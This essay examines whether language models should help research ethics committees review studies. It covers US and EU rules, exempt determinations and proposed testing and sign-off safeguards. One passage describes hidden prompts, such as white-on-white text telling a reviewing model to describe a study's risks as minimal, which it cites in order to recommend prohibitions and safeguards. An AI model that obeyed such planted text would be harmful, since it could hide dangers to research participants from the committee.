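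Some philosophers object to treating such a machine as an authority, because someone who follows its advice may act rightly without becoming better at moral reasoning. They would prefer a machine that prompts people to think. It might ask a committee member what evidence would make a placebo unacceptable before offering an opinion. This also has a practical advantage for the committee, since a member who has worked through the reasons can explain them to a participant.

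Hey and colleagues call it a "category mistake" to attribute moral values to a language model, and fear that such talk will encourage people to outsource ethical analysis. They favour tools that help researchers early in the design of a study and leave the researchers responsible for its ethics. Their warning is sensible, but a model's advice could still be useful even if the model has no values, just as a calculator can add up a tax bill without understanding tax. Models also still need to be tested for bias, because their advice can lean towards individualism whether or not they have values.

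Porsdam Mann and colleagues would let a model do more, including tentatively weighing risks and benefits, but would leave difficult judgements and final decisions to people. They acknowledge that even partial delegation may look like "an abdication of moral responsibility".

#### Should a committee without ethicists defer?

Seah goes further than the joint paper in the abstract of a conference talk, *Should Research Ethics Committees Defer to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that committees should consider deferring to a well-built model. Seah describes the argument as work in progress. In the slides, *Should RECs Defer to GenAI in Rendering Ethical Judgements?* (2025), Seah argues that committees ought to make appropriate ethical judgements, and that doing so takes moral expertise, which most committees lack. Some models will probably have more of this expertise than most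 committees, so Seah concludes that committees should use them.

Seah thinks intuition and life experience are not enough in some cases, such as potentially lethal research where voluntary euthanasia is legal, or a country's first challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. In the slides, Seah sketches a system that committee members could consult by voice or text during a meeting. The minutes would record their questions and its answers.

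The argument's stated conclusion is that AI should "assist" committees, but the abstract and a later slide recommend deferring to it. Members can weigh the reasons given by a model that assists them, but deferring means accepting its conclusion without being able to judge it. The argument supports assistance much better than deference. As evidence that models will have more moral expertise, the slides cite chatbots modelled on philosophers, such as PeterSinger.AI, but no test results. Experts can also disagree, as the two ethicists in Hey and colleagues' pilot did. And committees have lay members because whether a risk is acceptable is not purely a question for experts.

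Seah recognises that committee members without ethical training may be unable to judge a model's reasoning, and accepts that committees should recruit ethicists or philosophers. Until they do, Seah would have them defer to AI. But if this stopgap seemed to work, it could remove the pressure to recruit anyone.

### Committees with the fewest resources

The case for a stopgap is most pressing in poorer countries. *Proceedings from the CIHLMU 2025 symposium* describes Mozambique's national ethics committee, whose 13 members and chair are unpaid. They receive a growing number of protocols in Portuguese and English, and still meet in person with paper copies. The committee uses AI only for administrative screening, to identify incomplete submissions and ethical risks. Francis Kombe, who leads the African research ethics organisation EthiXPERT, has seen approvals take from several months to three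 years, according to SFA Foundation's *Rewriting ethical review rule book using artificial intelligence*.

Keymanthri Moodley, Rohit Malpani and Andreas Reis have criticised the use of Chat-IRB in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs). Their concerns include scarce resources, the review of research carried out in these countries, and automation bias. In their reply, *Chat-IRB for LMICs* (2026), Seah and colleagues concede that a tool suited to local conditions would be harder to build there, but argue that it could strengthen committees. WHO's report takes a position close to that of the three critics, all of whom worked on it. Reis helped lead the work, Malpani was the lead writer, and Moodley sat on the expert group.

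One dispute is about training. Seah and colleagues propose building on WHO or UNESCO programmes to create an always-available tool for teaching and review, in case foreign funding for ethics education ends. WHO replies, in effect, that training must come first, because inexperienced members are especially likely to defer to a model. Both could be right if the tool questioned new members about practice protocols before they used it on real ones. A tool that only gave them finished reviews would probably teach them little.

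Seah and colleagues also hope for a "minimal acceptable standard" of review where there are too few people to do it, especially when time is short. This would be an improvement for a committee that would otherwise approve an urgent study after barely reading it. But the minimum could easily become the norm. If rich countries kept human judgement for themselves and recommended machine review to poor ones, they would create the kind of double standard that WHO lists among the causes of exploitative research.

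WHO calls such exploitation "ethics dumping", in which researchers go to a country whose weak oversight allows practices forbidden elsewhere. A related abuse is "IRB shopping", or looking for the board most likely to approve a study. Seah and colleagues suggest a national Chat-IRB as a first line of defence against both. This is plausible because a system that received every application in a country could detect when researchers took a rejected study to a second committee. It could also compare the protections offered to local participants with those offered in the sponsor's country.

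Detecting a bad study is only part of the problem. WHO points out that local researchers who depend on foreign money may accept methods they would otherwise consider unethical, and that their participation can make a study look more credible to the committee. A machine may be harder to pressure because it isn't funded by grants, but the officials who act on its warnings may still depend on that money.

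An AI tool could bring foreign standards into ethics review. WHO warns that the languages, principles and precedents of one region may have little relevance in another. Seah and colleagues propose investing in open-access scholarship on research ethics in poorer countries, which would also serve as training data. That would help, but only once the scholarship exists. Ownership also matters, because a foreign company that collected African committees' records, trained a model on them and sold the model back to them would be doing something close to what WHO calls "health data colonialism".

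Tools can also be built locally. EthiXPERT has added an AI model to RHInnO Ethics, an online system that more than 30 committees in ten African countries use. The AI summarises long protocols and makes no final decisions. iAfrica quotes Kombe as saying that reviews that could take six months or more now take one to four weeks. This is the developer's own figure, it doesn't show whether the reviews got better, and some of the gain may come from replacing paper with an online system. The project is still some evidence that committees can get help with reading while making the ethical judgements themselves.

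International studies give a further reason to keep the judgement local. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, requires approval from committees in both the sponsoring and the host country. The host committee can protect its own people only if it can reach a different answer. If both committees relied on the same model, the second approval would add very little protection.

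## Do current rules allow an AI system to review research?

The main US rules don't mention AI. They give the power to approve a study to the members of a board, and almost all their requirements for members assume the member is human. An AI system can advise those members, but it can't lawfully replace them for any study that needs full-board or expedited review. The rules don't specify who decides that a study is exempt, however, so a university could probably leave many of those determinations to software today.

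### Studies that need a board's approval

The Common Rule requires a board to have at least five members, including at least one with no other tie to the institution, either directly or through close family. It bars members with a conflicting interest from reviewing a study. The FDA's rules, in the eCFR text of June 2026, are similar. They also require a list of members that gives each one's name, earned degrees, relevant experience and any employment by the institution.

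Neither set of rules says that a member must be human, and Hosseini and colleagues want regulators to close this gap. Someone who wanted to seat a chatbot on a board could cite it. But the rules refer to members' degrees and family ties, which a program doesn't have, and the FDA's rules refer to members as men, women and "persons". An inspector who found a language model listed as a member would probably treat it as a violation.

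Counting a model as a board member could let the board meet with fewer people. The FDA's rules and the Labor Department's copy of the Common Rule, which FindLaw's *IRB functions and operations* reproduces, both require a majority of members to attend the meeting and a majority of those present to approve the study. On a board of eight people, five must attend. If the board counted a model as a ninth member, the majority would still be five, so the board could meet with the model and only four of its eight people present.

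The nearest legal parallel to an AI adviser is an outside expert. A board may invite experts to help with questions beyond its own expertise, but these experts can't vote. The rules control who votes but not how voters prepare, so they don't stop members from also reading a model's report.

That leaves a lot of room for rubber-stamping. Under the FDA's rules, the minutes must record who attended, how many voted each way, why the board required changes or rejected a study, and how it settled disputed points. They needn't explain an approval that nobody disputed. If five members unanimously approved the sleeping-drug trial after reading only a model's summary, their minutes could look proper. The members would still have failed in their duty to determine that the trial met every approval criterion, but an inspector would find that hard to prove.

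The rules don't allow a hospital director to let a model approve studies and accept responsibility for its decisions. An institution's officials can block a study after the board approves it, but they can't substitute their own approval for the board's.

#### Expedited review

Expedited review needs only one person, who can't reject a study. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, that person must be the board's chair or an experienced member the chair has designated. A model can't fill the role because it isn't a member. It could draft the whole review for the member to adopt, and the rules don't specify how much the member must do personally. A member who approved the draft without reading the protocol could hardly claim to have carried out the review, though someone reading the file might not be able to tell.

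A small difference in wording between the FDA's rules and the current Common Rule could affect how much a reviewer leaves to an AI tool. The FDA allows expedited review of a study on its list if the reviewer has found that it involves no more than minimal risk. Under the Common Rule, a listed study qualifies *unless* the reviewer determines that it involves more than minimal risk. A Common Rule reviewer can therefore use the procedure without first reaching a conclusion about risk, and has less reason to stop and consider the level of risk if a tool raises no concern. Reviewers under both sets of rules must still apply the approval criteria, including those on risk.

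Sponsors of drug trials also have a strong financial reason to avoid relying on an AI system's approval. The FDA may refuse to consider data from a trial that a properly constituted board didn't approve, so a company could spend years on a trial and then be unable to use the results. The agency can also stop a board from approving new studies, or disqualify a board that repeatedly breaks the rules in ways that harm participants' rights or welfare.

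### Exempt studies

At most universities, someone other than the researcher decides whether a study is exempt. This practice comes from official guidance and local policy, not the regulations. OHRP's answers to common questions, published by HHS, state that the regulations don't specify who makes the determination or require anyone besides the investigator to take part. The regulations do require the determination to be correct, so that studies that aren't exempt go to a board.

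OHRP recommends that investigators not decide alone whether their own studies are exempt, because they have an interest in the answer. It also advises institutions to specify who is responsible for these decisions, by name, role or position, and to record which exemption applies. An institution that wants to avoid delays could write a checklist of questions that an investigator can easily answer yes or no, with certain answers leading to a clear conclusion that the study is exempt. The investigator could then file the checklist and start the study without waiting for anyone to read it. A web form could serve the same purpose. OHRP's main concern is whether the procedure leads to correct determinations.

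OHRP wrote this advice for the pre-2018 Common Rule, but the 2018 revision kept the same flexibility. Automation could enter ethics review most easily through exempt determinations, because they need no vote or meeting, the criteria are fairly specific, and federal officials have already described a procedure in which no person reviews the answers before the study begins.

A language model would go further than OHRP's web form, which only applies fixed logic to the investigator's answers. Suppose the form for the student sleep survey asks, "Will you record anything that could identify a respondent?" The researcher answers no, forgetting that the questionnaire has a box for an email address. The form accepts the answer, but a model that also read the questionnaire could notice the box. But the form always treats the same answers the same way, and an auditor can inspect its logic, whereas a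 model might misread the questionnaire or change its answer from one run to the next.

Some exempt studies still need review by a person. If the sleep survey records email addresses alongside answers about illegal drugs, it can be exempt only after a limited review of its privacy protections. The board or one of its experienced members must do that review. A survey that recorded no identifying information would not need it. Software could identify when the review is needed but couldn't carry it out.

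| Type of study | Who decides under the Common Rule | Could software decide? | Under FDA rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | A majority of the members at a valid meeting | No | The same |
| Expedited | The chair or a designated experienced member | No | The same |
| Exempt after limited review | The board, its chair or an experienced member carries out the limited review | No | No equivalent exemption |
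| Other exempt studies | The rules don't specify | Probably, if its determinations are correct | Very few exemptions |

The FDA's exemptions are too narrow to allow much automation, and no version of the sleeping-drug trial would qualify for one. Apart from some studies that began before July 1981, they cover only certain taste tests and consumer studies of food, and the emergency use of an experimental product, which the doctor must report to the board within five working days.

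Institutions can also be stricter than the regulations. At Ohio State University, designated staff or board members decide whether a study is exempt. Investigators may not decide this themselves, and they can't collect data until the office has approved their request. A university with a policy like this would have to change it before software could make the decision.

### The exemption tool that the government dropped

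The US government once proposed to build such software itself. In September 2015, HHS and 15 other departments and agencies published a draft revision of the Common Rule that included an "exemption determination tool". The investigator would enter facts about the study, and the tool would determine whether the study was exempt. *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the Federal Register notice that announced the final rule, explains how the tool would have worked and why the departments left it out.

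Institutions could have chosen whether to use the tool and who could operate it. If the investigator entered accurate information, the institution could have relied on the result as a "safe harbor", meaning that regulators would accept it. The tool's output would also have served as the official record. If an institution didn't use the tool for a study, someone who knew the exemption categories would have had to decide whether the study was exempt.

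About 280 of the more than 2,100 public comments on the draft addressed this proposal, and they were split roughly evenly. Supporters hoped the tool would shorten the long waits some researchers faced for a determination, but many attached conditions. A large majority of those who commented on the proposal felt unable to judge a tool they had not seen. Many wanted the departments to agree on a single tool, develop it with research administrators, and have institutions and investigators test it before anyone relied on it.

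The opponents raised several problems that would also apply to a language model:

- Investigators might enter false or misleading answers to get the result they wanted. Other commenters replied that they could already do this in an ordinary application, and that a good tool could check some of the answers.
- The categories were so subtle that even experienced staff might struggle with them, so an honest investigator could easily enter the wrong answer.
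- Researchers would lose their conversations with board staff, which taught them how the rules applied to their work.
- The safe harbor probably wouldn't protect an institution if an injured participant sued.

One large research university questioned whether anyone needed the tool, since a well-run office should spend very little time on an exempt study. That is a fair reply to the complaint about delays for offices with enough staff, but not for a one-person office with a backlog.

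Stockdale, a critic whom the trade publisher Relias Media interviewed about the draft, gave an example of why the categories are hard to apply. One exemption covers research in "commonly accepted educational settings". Most people think this means schools, but Stockdale's colleagues thought a library might count, depending on what happened there. A yes-or-no question about the setting would hide that disagreement. A language model could explain both readings, but someone would still have to choose between them. When the departments dropped the tool, Stockdale called it "a terrible idea" in Relias Media's *Common Rule Change Took Six Years to Complete*.

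The departments were less hostile to the tool. They left it out of the final rule of January 2017 "at this time", and acknowledged that people had found it hard to comment on something they couldn't see. But they still believed that a well-designed, tested and validated tool could be a quick way to make these determinations, and promised to keep exploring the idea. If they developed one, they would publish a separate notice and ask for comments on it.

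The 2015 draft would have allowed only the federal tool or a knowledgeable person to make an exempt determination, and would have required institutions to keep a record. The final rule contains neither requirement, so an institution is freer to use an untested tool of its own than it would have been under the draft. But it lacks the safe harbor. HHS keeps the final say on whether a study it funds is exempt, so if the institution's software wrongly exempts one, the institution is responsible for research that went ahead without the review it needed.

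A university could now easily answer the objection that nobody had seen the tool by publishing its software and the results on a set of past applications. Those results might not be good enough, judging by the University of Texas at Arlington's routing rules. Past human decisions would also be a weak benchmark, given the errors that Hall and colleagues found among exempt protocols.

### Waivers and research outside the rules

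US regulators could allow a trial of AI review without rewriting their regulations. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the head of a department can waive some or all of the Common Rule for particular studies or classes of research. Any alternative procedure must be consistent with the principles of the Belmont Report, and the department must normally justify the waiver in a notice published in advance. The FDA can waive any of its requirements for institutional review boards, including the requirement for review, if a sponsor applies.

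An agency could use this power to let a model review a class of simple surveys while board members checked its decisions. The agency would have to explain publicly how the arrangement respected participants, which is more openness than institutions owe when they automate exempt determinations.

Much research also falls outside the federal rules. The Common Rule covers studies that a participating department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Institutions could once tick a box on their agreement with the government to extend the rules to all their research, whoever paid for it. The 2017 revision removed the box. The departments hoped this would encourage institutions to try more flexible ways of overseeing low-risk studies that receive no federal funding, while protecting participants equally well.

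The student sleep survey may well be such a study. If no federal agency funds or regulates it, federal law wouldn't stop the university from letting a model review it, even with the email addresses and the question about drugs. State law or the university's own policy might, and a journal might refuse to publish the results without a board's approval. But for low-risk research like this, the main limits on automation are often ones the institution can change.

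### Europe and the Declaration of Helsinki

International and European rules are more explicit that people must do the reviewing. The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, which isn't itself a law, requires a committee's members and staff together to have adequate education, training, qualifications and diversity. The committee must also know the local circumstances and include at least one member of the public. The mention of staff matters because they are the people most likely to rely on a tool during pre-review.

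The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires a reasonable number of qualified people and at least one layperson to assess a drug trial application together. It leaves the make-up of ethics committees and much of their procedure to each country. An AI system could help the assessors read the application, but its assessment alone would not satisfy the regulation.

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties, including human oversight, on high-risk systems, but a tool that reviews research ethics probably wouldn't have to meet them. The high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, university admissions, credit scoring and assistance to judges, but not the ethics review of research. Some medical software is also high-risk, but a program that reads protocols doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. A review tool's mistakes could nevertheless expose people to dangerous experiments. The rules on clinical trials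 would still protect participants in drug trials, but they don't apply to a sociologist's interviews.

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (third version, completed in May 2026) come closer to addressing the question. The guidelines, which are not binding, advise researchers not to use generative AI substantially in work that could affect other researchers, such as peer review or the evaluation of proposals. Reviewers may use it to look up background information, but using it to draft a review or to help them understand a paper's main elements counts as substantial use. Funding bodies may use AI to improve their internal processes, but not to assess a project's scientific content.

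The guidelines address researchers, research organisations and funders. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr, 2026), a newsletter for people who oversee research, points out that they leave out ethics committees. If a committee applied the same standard to itself, it could use a model to check for missing attachments but not to summarise a protocol for its members. That would exclude much of what *Chat-IRB* proposes, as well as the summaries that African committees can already get through RHInnO Ethics.

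The Commission's reasons apply only partly to ethics review. One is that uploading unpublished work could expose it, but an institution can reduce that risk by running the model itself, as the guidelines recommend where possible. The other is that a model's errors and biases could lead to unfair assessments. Peer review mainly affects the researcher whose paper or grant is under review, whereas an ethics committee also has to protect participants. If a committee refuses all substantial help from AI, it won't treat researchers unfairly because of a model's mistake, but it may miss a danger to participants that the model would have found.

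The May 2026 version also warns funders about hidden prompts, instructions in a document that a human reader can't see but an AI system may follow. For example, a researcher could put white text on a white page telling the model to describe the study's risks as minimal. The guidelines recommend that funders prohibit hidden prompts and build safeguards into their computer systems. techinhsr also advises American boards that use AI for screening to adopt a policy on hidden prompts. They are more dangerous for an ethics committee than for most funders, because a successful one could conceal a risk to someone's health.

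### Guidance on studies of AI is not guidance on using it

Most official documents about AI and ethics committees concern studies that test AI or use it on participants' data. If a hospital wants to try software that reads chest X-rays, this guidance can help the committee ask what happens when the software is wrong, but it doesn't help the committee decide whether a language model may summarise the hospital's protocol.

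SACHRP's *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers how boards review studies that involve AI. The committee, which advises HHS, couldn't agree on a concise description of AI that it thought would be authoritative, because the field was changing fast and people used the terms differently. A companion document, SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also concerns AI in research on human subjects. MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), from a research policy centre linked to Harvard, takes boards through initial questions and ethical considerations for clinical studies. techinhsr recommends another framework, which sorts studies of AI into three stages: development, validation and real-world use.

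Despite its title, WCG's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Ethical Review by IRBs* is mostly about the studies boards receive rather than the tools they use. It covers topics such as which AI projects could be exempt and what a consent form should disclose. WCG also notes that there are no AI-specific federal regulations for boards to follow.

According to techinhsr, NIH already restricts the use of AI in both writing and reviewing grant applications. The same study may therefore face explicit limits on AI when a scientist reviews it for funding, but only the general rules on membership and voting when a board later decides whether it is safe enough for participants.

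WHO and Britain's Health Research Authority have started to address ethics committees' own use of AI, but only in broad terms. In the United States, an ethics review office can use AI to draft its feedback, as Northeastern University's does, as long as authorized people make the decisions. But the membership and voting rules set no standard for how accurate the drafts must be or how carefully anyone must check them.

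## What tests, sign-off and appeals would AI-assisted review need?

US rules set no standard for AI-assisted review, so a committee that wants one must write its own. Suppose a hospital's ethics committee is considering a tool that lists possible problems in each submission, and is about to receive the sleeping-drug trial. US rules already require some of the safeguards the trial would need. Porsdam Mann and colleagues have proposed others, as have Hosseini and colleagues. The rest are inferences from how tools and committees have failed.

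| Stage | Safeguard | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Test the tool on benchmark tasks | Published proposal |
| Before use | Include planted flaws and sound protocols, then run the tool silently | Inference |
| Review | Members, not software, approve any study that needs a board's approval | US rule |
| Review | People finish their own review before they use the AI | Published proposal |
| Review | Reviewers sign a statement of what they read and judged | Inference |
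| Records | Keep protocols, minutes and letters for at least three years | US rule |
| Records | Track where decisions differ from the AI's output, and why | Published proposal |
| Disclosure | Tell researchers, participants and the public about the AI | Published proposal |
| Afterwards | Give researchers written reasons for a disapproval and a chance to respond | US rule |
| Afterwards | Let participants' complaints reopen an approval, and have outsiders audit approvals | Inference |

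### Testing on planted flaws

The *Chat-IRB* proposal calls for benchmark tasks but doesn't specify what they should contain. For a tool that looks for problems, a natural choice is a mix of sound protocols and ones in which experts have planted flaws. Government investigators tested three boards in a similar way with their fake surgical device.

Tests could follow the design of *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), a peer-review experiment that inserted 145 verifiable errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, found 12.1% of the errors under ordinary instructions and 22.2% when one added sentence told them to verify the paper. They found fewer errors and gave higher scores when shown the figures as well as the text. Stronger models may do better, but these results are a reason to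 test a tool with the exact instructions and file formats the office will use.

Alharbi used papers from a conference held after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have already learned about them. The experiment also gave some papers authors from prestigious institutions and others authors from less prestigious ones, which made no difference to the scores or the errors found. An ethics office could run the same test by varying investigators' CVs, since the Johns Hopkins board had trusted a researcher it knew to be experienced.

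Testers should pair each flawed protocol with a version that corrects the flaw. If the tool warns about dependence both when the sleeping-drug consent form omits the risk and when the form explains it clearly, the warning doesn't show that the tool noticed the omission. The corrected versions also help estimate the false alarm rate, though only roughly if the set is small. If the tool wrongly flags 20 of 100 sound protocols, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%.

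Testers should check the tool's references too. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of facts drawn from ten sources and asked a model to check it. The model accepted nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also missed swapped columns and rows that together put wrong entries in 40 cells, and it cited page numbers to support those entries. Reviewers therefore can't assume that a page cited in an AI report supports the finding.

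Committee members should take the same test, first without the tool and then with it. Otherwise the office won't know whether the tool improves on what its members already do.

### Why ten cases are not enough

Even if the tool catches the planted flaw in all ten flawed protocols, its true miss rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A tool with miss rate m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of a perfect score on n independent cases, so one that misses 26% of flaws would still have about a 5% chance of catching all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

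Setting (1 − m)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit for any number of cases:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Flawed cases, none missed | Highest miss rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger tests, dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. One miss in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the office would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1%.

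How low the limit should be depends on what the tool will do. In the earlier illustration, a tool had to catch 67% of flaws before it helped a committee that also read each study, and a perfect score on ten cases would be just enough to show that. A tool that cleared studies alone would need far more evidence, because nobody else would catch what it missed.

The calculation holds only if the test cases resemble the flaws the office wants to catch. Testing the tool on 300 missing signatures does not show whether it notices unfair recruitment, so each serious kind of flaw needs its own set of test cases. Thirty small variations on each of ten protocols also test the tool much less thoroughly than 300 different protocols would. Even a varied set leaves out flaws that the experts planting them have not thought of.

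Few offices could collect enough real flaws. If 3% of submissions had a serious flaw, an office with 700 submissions a year, like the one at the University of Texas at Arlington, would receive 21 flawed submissions a year and need about 14 years to collect 300. Offices could instead share cases with planted flaws, provided they kept vendors from seeing them.

Small tests also make it easy to pick a version that was merely lucky. A tool that misses one flaw in ten has a 35% chance of a perfect score on ten cases. If a vendor tests five such versions and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 88%. The vendor could advertise that version in good faith. The office should run the final test itself, on cases the vendor has never seen.

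### Running the tool silently

A tool that passes its initial tests should next be run on real submissions for several months, while committee members work without seeing its reports. This exposes it to scanned attachments, contradictory drafts and local policies that a test set may lack. After each decision, someone outside the committee can compare the tool's findings with the members', without knowing which are which.

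The overlap between the flaws the committee finds and those the AI tool finds gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the committee finds 16 serious flaws and the tool finds 15, of which 12 are the same. Together they found 19. The tool caught 12 of the committee's 16, or 75%. If its 15 are also 75% of all the flaws, there are 20 in total, and both missed one. But this assumes that the tool and the members miss flaws independently. If both tend to overlook the same kinds of harm, such as those that depend on local circumstances, the number missed is higher.

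A silent trial of the tool also creates an ethical problem. If the tool flags that the sleeping-drug consent form omits the risk of dependence and the committee misses the omission, the office can't let the drug study begin just to avoid affecting the comparison between them. One person without a vote should read the tool's serious warnings after the committee decides and before the study starts, and should be able to send the study back to the committee.

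#### Past decisions and new versions

Porsdam Mann and colleagues would also compare the tool's decisions with the board's previous ones. This is easy, but high agreement is weak evidence that the tool reviews well. If a committee eventually approved 95 of its last 100 studies, a program that always answered "approve" would agree with it 95% of the time without detecting any problems. A better tool could score lower because it would disagree with the committee whenever it caught something the committee had overlooked. The comparison is more useful for finding disagreements that outsiders can examine.

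The office has to repeat the planted-flaw test whenever the model changes, because a vendor's update may improve the tool's writing but make it worse at noticing omissions. A change to the instructions or to how software converts files also calls for a new test. In Alharbi's experiment, adding one sentence to the instructions nearly doubled the share of errors found. Replacing one policy in the document store might need only a short check that the tool cites the new policy.

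Retesting takes much less work than the first test because the answers already exist. But if an office keeps adjusting the tool's instructions until it passes the same 300 cases, the office will learn little from the final score. It should hold some cases back and add new ones. An outside specialist could help. Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources*, a set of guides for review offices, suggests that AI experts advise boards on whether, when and how to use such tools. Whoever recommended buying the tool shouldn't also grade its test.

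### Reading first, then opening the report

The application form for the sleeping-drug trial asks whether AI helped the researchers write their application. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, want researchers to disclose such help and take full responsibility for what they submit. Hosseini and colleagues suggest attaching the AI's output if the AI did more than define terms, check grammar or improve readability. A reviewer could then ask whether the researchers intend to carry out the safeguards the AI wrote for them.

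Office staff use the tool to look for missing attachments. The assigned reviewer then reads the protocol and consent form and writes down any concerns. The software saves these notes in a form nobody can edit, and only then displays the AI report. The result might look like this:

| Concern | Reviewer's first notes | AI report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form promises that the pill will work | Yes | Yes | Researchers rewrite the sentence |
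| The form omits dependence | No | Yes | Researchers add the risk |
| Participants may drive home drowsy | Yes | No | Researchers pay for taxis |
| The clinic's director recruits the director's own patients | Yes | No | Someone outside the clinic recruits |
| The protocol has no data security plan | No | Yes | Reviewer rejects the flag, because the plan is in an appendix |

By reading first, the reviewer found two concerns that weren't in the tool's report, then found one in the report that they had missed. If the reviewer had opened the report first, the list might have ended with the tool's three items. Even if the reviewer had still found the other two, nobody could tell from the record what the reviewer would have noticed without the tool, or whether the tool had helped.

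Hosseini and colleagues proposed using the AI after the human review. Saving both the human and AI reviews goes beyond their proposal, but it would let the office keep testing the tool in normal use. If the tool's share of the useful findings rises while reviewers' first notes get shorter, reviewers may be leaving the work to the tool. The tool may also have improved, so the office would need to check using new planted cases.

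To limit the extra work, a committee could ask only the assigned reviewers to write initial notes, and give the other members both lists before the meeting. This would mean fewer independent readings, so it suits a routine study better than the first human trial of a new drug.

### What a signature should attest

Hosseini and colleagues argue that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, because people can be present at every stage and still let an error through. A signature under the words "I have reviewed the AI report" would prove little more than presence. For the sleeping-drug trial, the assigned reviewer should be able to sign this:

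- I read the full protocol and consent form, and recorded my concerns before opening the AI report.
- I checked the report's serious findings against the documents, and gave a reason for each one I rejected.
- In my judgement the study meets every approval criterion, and I have written down why its main risks are acceptable.
- I have no conflicting interest, and I had enough time and knowledge to judge the study or asked for help.

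The full board still has to vote. The chair can certify that a valid meeting approved the study, but can't attest to what other members read.

US record-keeping rules require more explanation for caution than for approval. Under the Common Rule text published by HHS, an expedited reviewer must document the reason for deciding that a listed study involves more than minimal risk, but not for accepting it as minimal risk. The rules on minutes likewise don't require reasons for approval. An AI report with no warnings would make it even easier to approve a study without explanation. A committee can correct this by requiring a few sentences of explanation for every approval.

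Some members will sign off without reading the protocol. With the committee's advance agreement, the office could occasionally send reviewers a mock protocol with a planted flaw that the AI report omits. If reviewers repeatedly miss such flaws, their signatures provide little assurance, and the office should give them more time, train them or withdraw the tool.

#### Studies that software should not clear alone

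The law already requires a human reviewer for full-board, expedited and limited review. For other studies, several federal limits on exemptions could serve as automatic stops. Under HHS's extra protections for children, researchers can't use the usual exemption to survey or interview them, and most research aimed at prisoners can't be exempt. A study with a harmless behavioural task loses its exemption if it deceives people about its purpose, unless they agreed beforehand to be misled.

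Some studies are legally exempt but still unsuitable for review by software alone. A person should look at any study whose participants depend on the researcher, such as students surveyed by their own lecturer. A person should also look at any study whose risks depend on a particular community, whose application contradicts its attachments, or whose type is missing from the tool's tests. An anonymous survey about sleep that doesn't ask for email addresses or include sensitive questions could go ahead without human review if the tool had passed a large enough test. The office should still check a random sample of such surveys.

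### What to record

US boards must keep research proposals, minutes and their correspondence with investigators. For a study that goes ahead, they must keep the records for at least three years after it ends and let federal officials inspect them. The rules don't mention AI output. If a model drafts a letter that the board sends, the board must keep the letter, but apparently not the draft or a person's changes to it.

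For the sleeping-drug trial, the office should be able to reconstruct what the tool received and what people did with its answer. The file should contain:

- the model's exact version, the instructions, and the version of the document store
- the documents the tool read, and the date
- the full output, including warnings that the reviewer rejected
- the reviewer's first notes
- each change or override, who made it and why.

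The record of a review needs more than the model's name, because the vendor may retire the model, and even the same version may answer differently on a second run. The audits proposed in *Chat-IRB* would reveal little if overrides were recorded without reasons. The record should also include each question to the researcher and its answer, because the Johns Hopkins board had no record of even sending its members' questions.

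Keeping a full record may make members write less frankly if they expect a court to read their notes, and every stored protocol is another confidential document to protect. Access controls can reduce the risk to confidentiality. The loss of frankness is harder to avoid, but recording approvals without reasons would protect members' privacy while making it harder to find out later what went wrong. Three years may also be too short for social harms, which can appear much later.

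### Telling researchers and participants

Before submitting a protocol, researchers should know which AI tool will read it, who operates the tool and whether the operator keeps the text. The committee's letter should separate required changes from optional suggestions. A named person should be able to explain each required change, because researchers can't address a concern if the only reason given is "the system flagged it."

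Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that boards should be open with researchers, participants and the public about their use of language models, and could consult these groups before and after adopting a model. Hosseini and colleagues warn that disclosure doesn't solve the problem of responsibility. An AI's initial sorting of applications can influence reviewers even if they know an AI did it.

The US consent rules don't specifically require a form to describe how the board reviewed the study. A sentence about AI would probably not help anyone decide whether to take the sleeping drug, and it might falsely suggest extra safety. A public page listing the tool's tasks, test results and known weaknesses would be more useful, and the form could link to it. But if software alone exempted a study, the information sheet should state that no committee member examined it, because people may otherwise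 assume that one did.

### Reasons, replies and the limits on overruling a board

If the board rejects the sleeping-drug trial, section 46.109 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to give the investigator its reasons in writing and an opportunity to respond in person or in writing. The FDA's rule in the eCFR requires the same. The investigator might reply that the board had relied on an AI's mistaken account of an earlier trial. The board could check that claim against the AI's saved output.

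This is a right to answer the board, but the same board still decides. WCG IRB, a commercial reviewer, gives requests for reconsideration the same scheduling priority as new submissions and charges no fee, according to its policy page *Reconsiderations*. An AI-assisted board could also have a member who hadn't used the original report reread the study.

The federal right to reasons covers only disapprovals. A board that requires changes must notify the investigator in writing, but the rule doesn't require the notice to explain them. This matters for AI-assisted review because a model that lists eight problems for almost every study would lead to many more needless changes than disapprovals. Boards should therefore give reasons for required changes too.

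Under section 46.112, hospital officials may not approve research that the board hasn't approved, though they may block research that it has. The FDA's version, in eCFR's *Review by institution*, has the same limit. This limit protects participants from an institution that wants the income or prestige of a trial. It also prevents a hospital from using a favourable AI report to overrule the board, however well the tool performed in tests.

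### When the committee's advice does not bind

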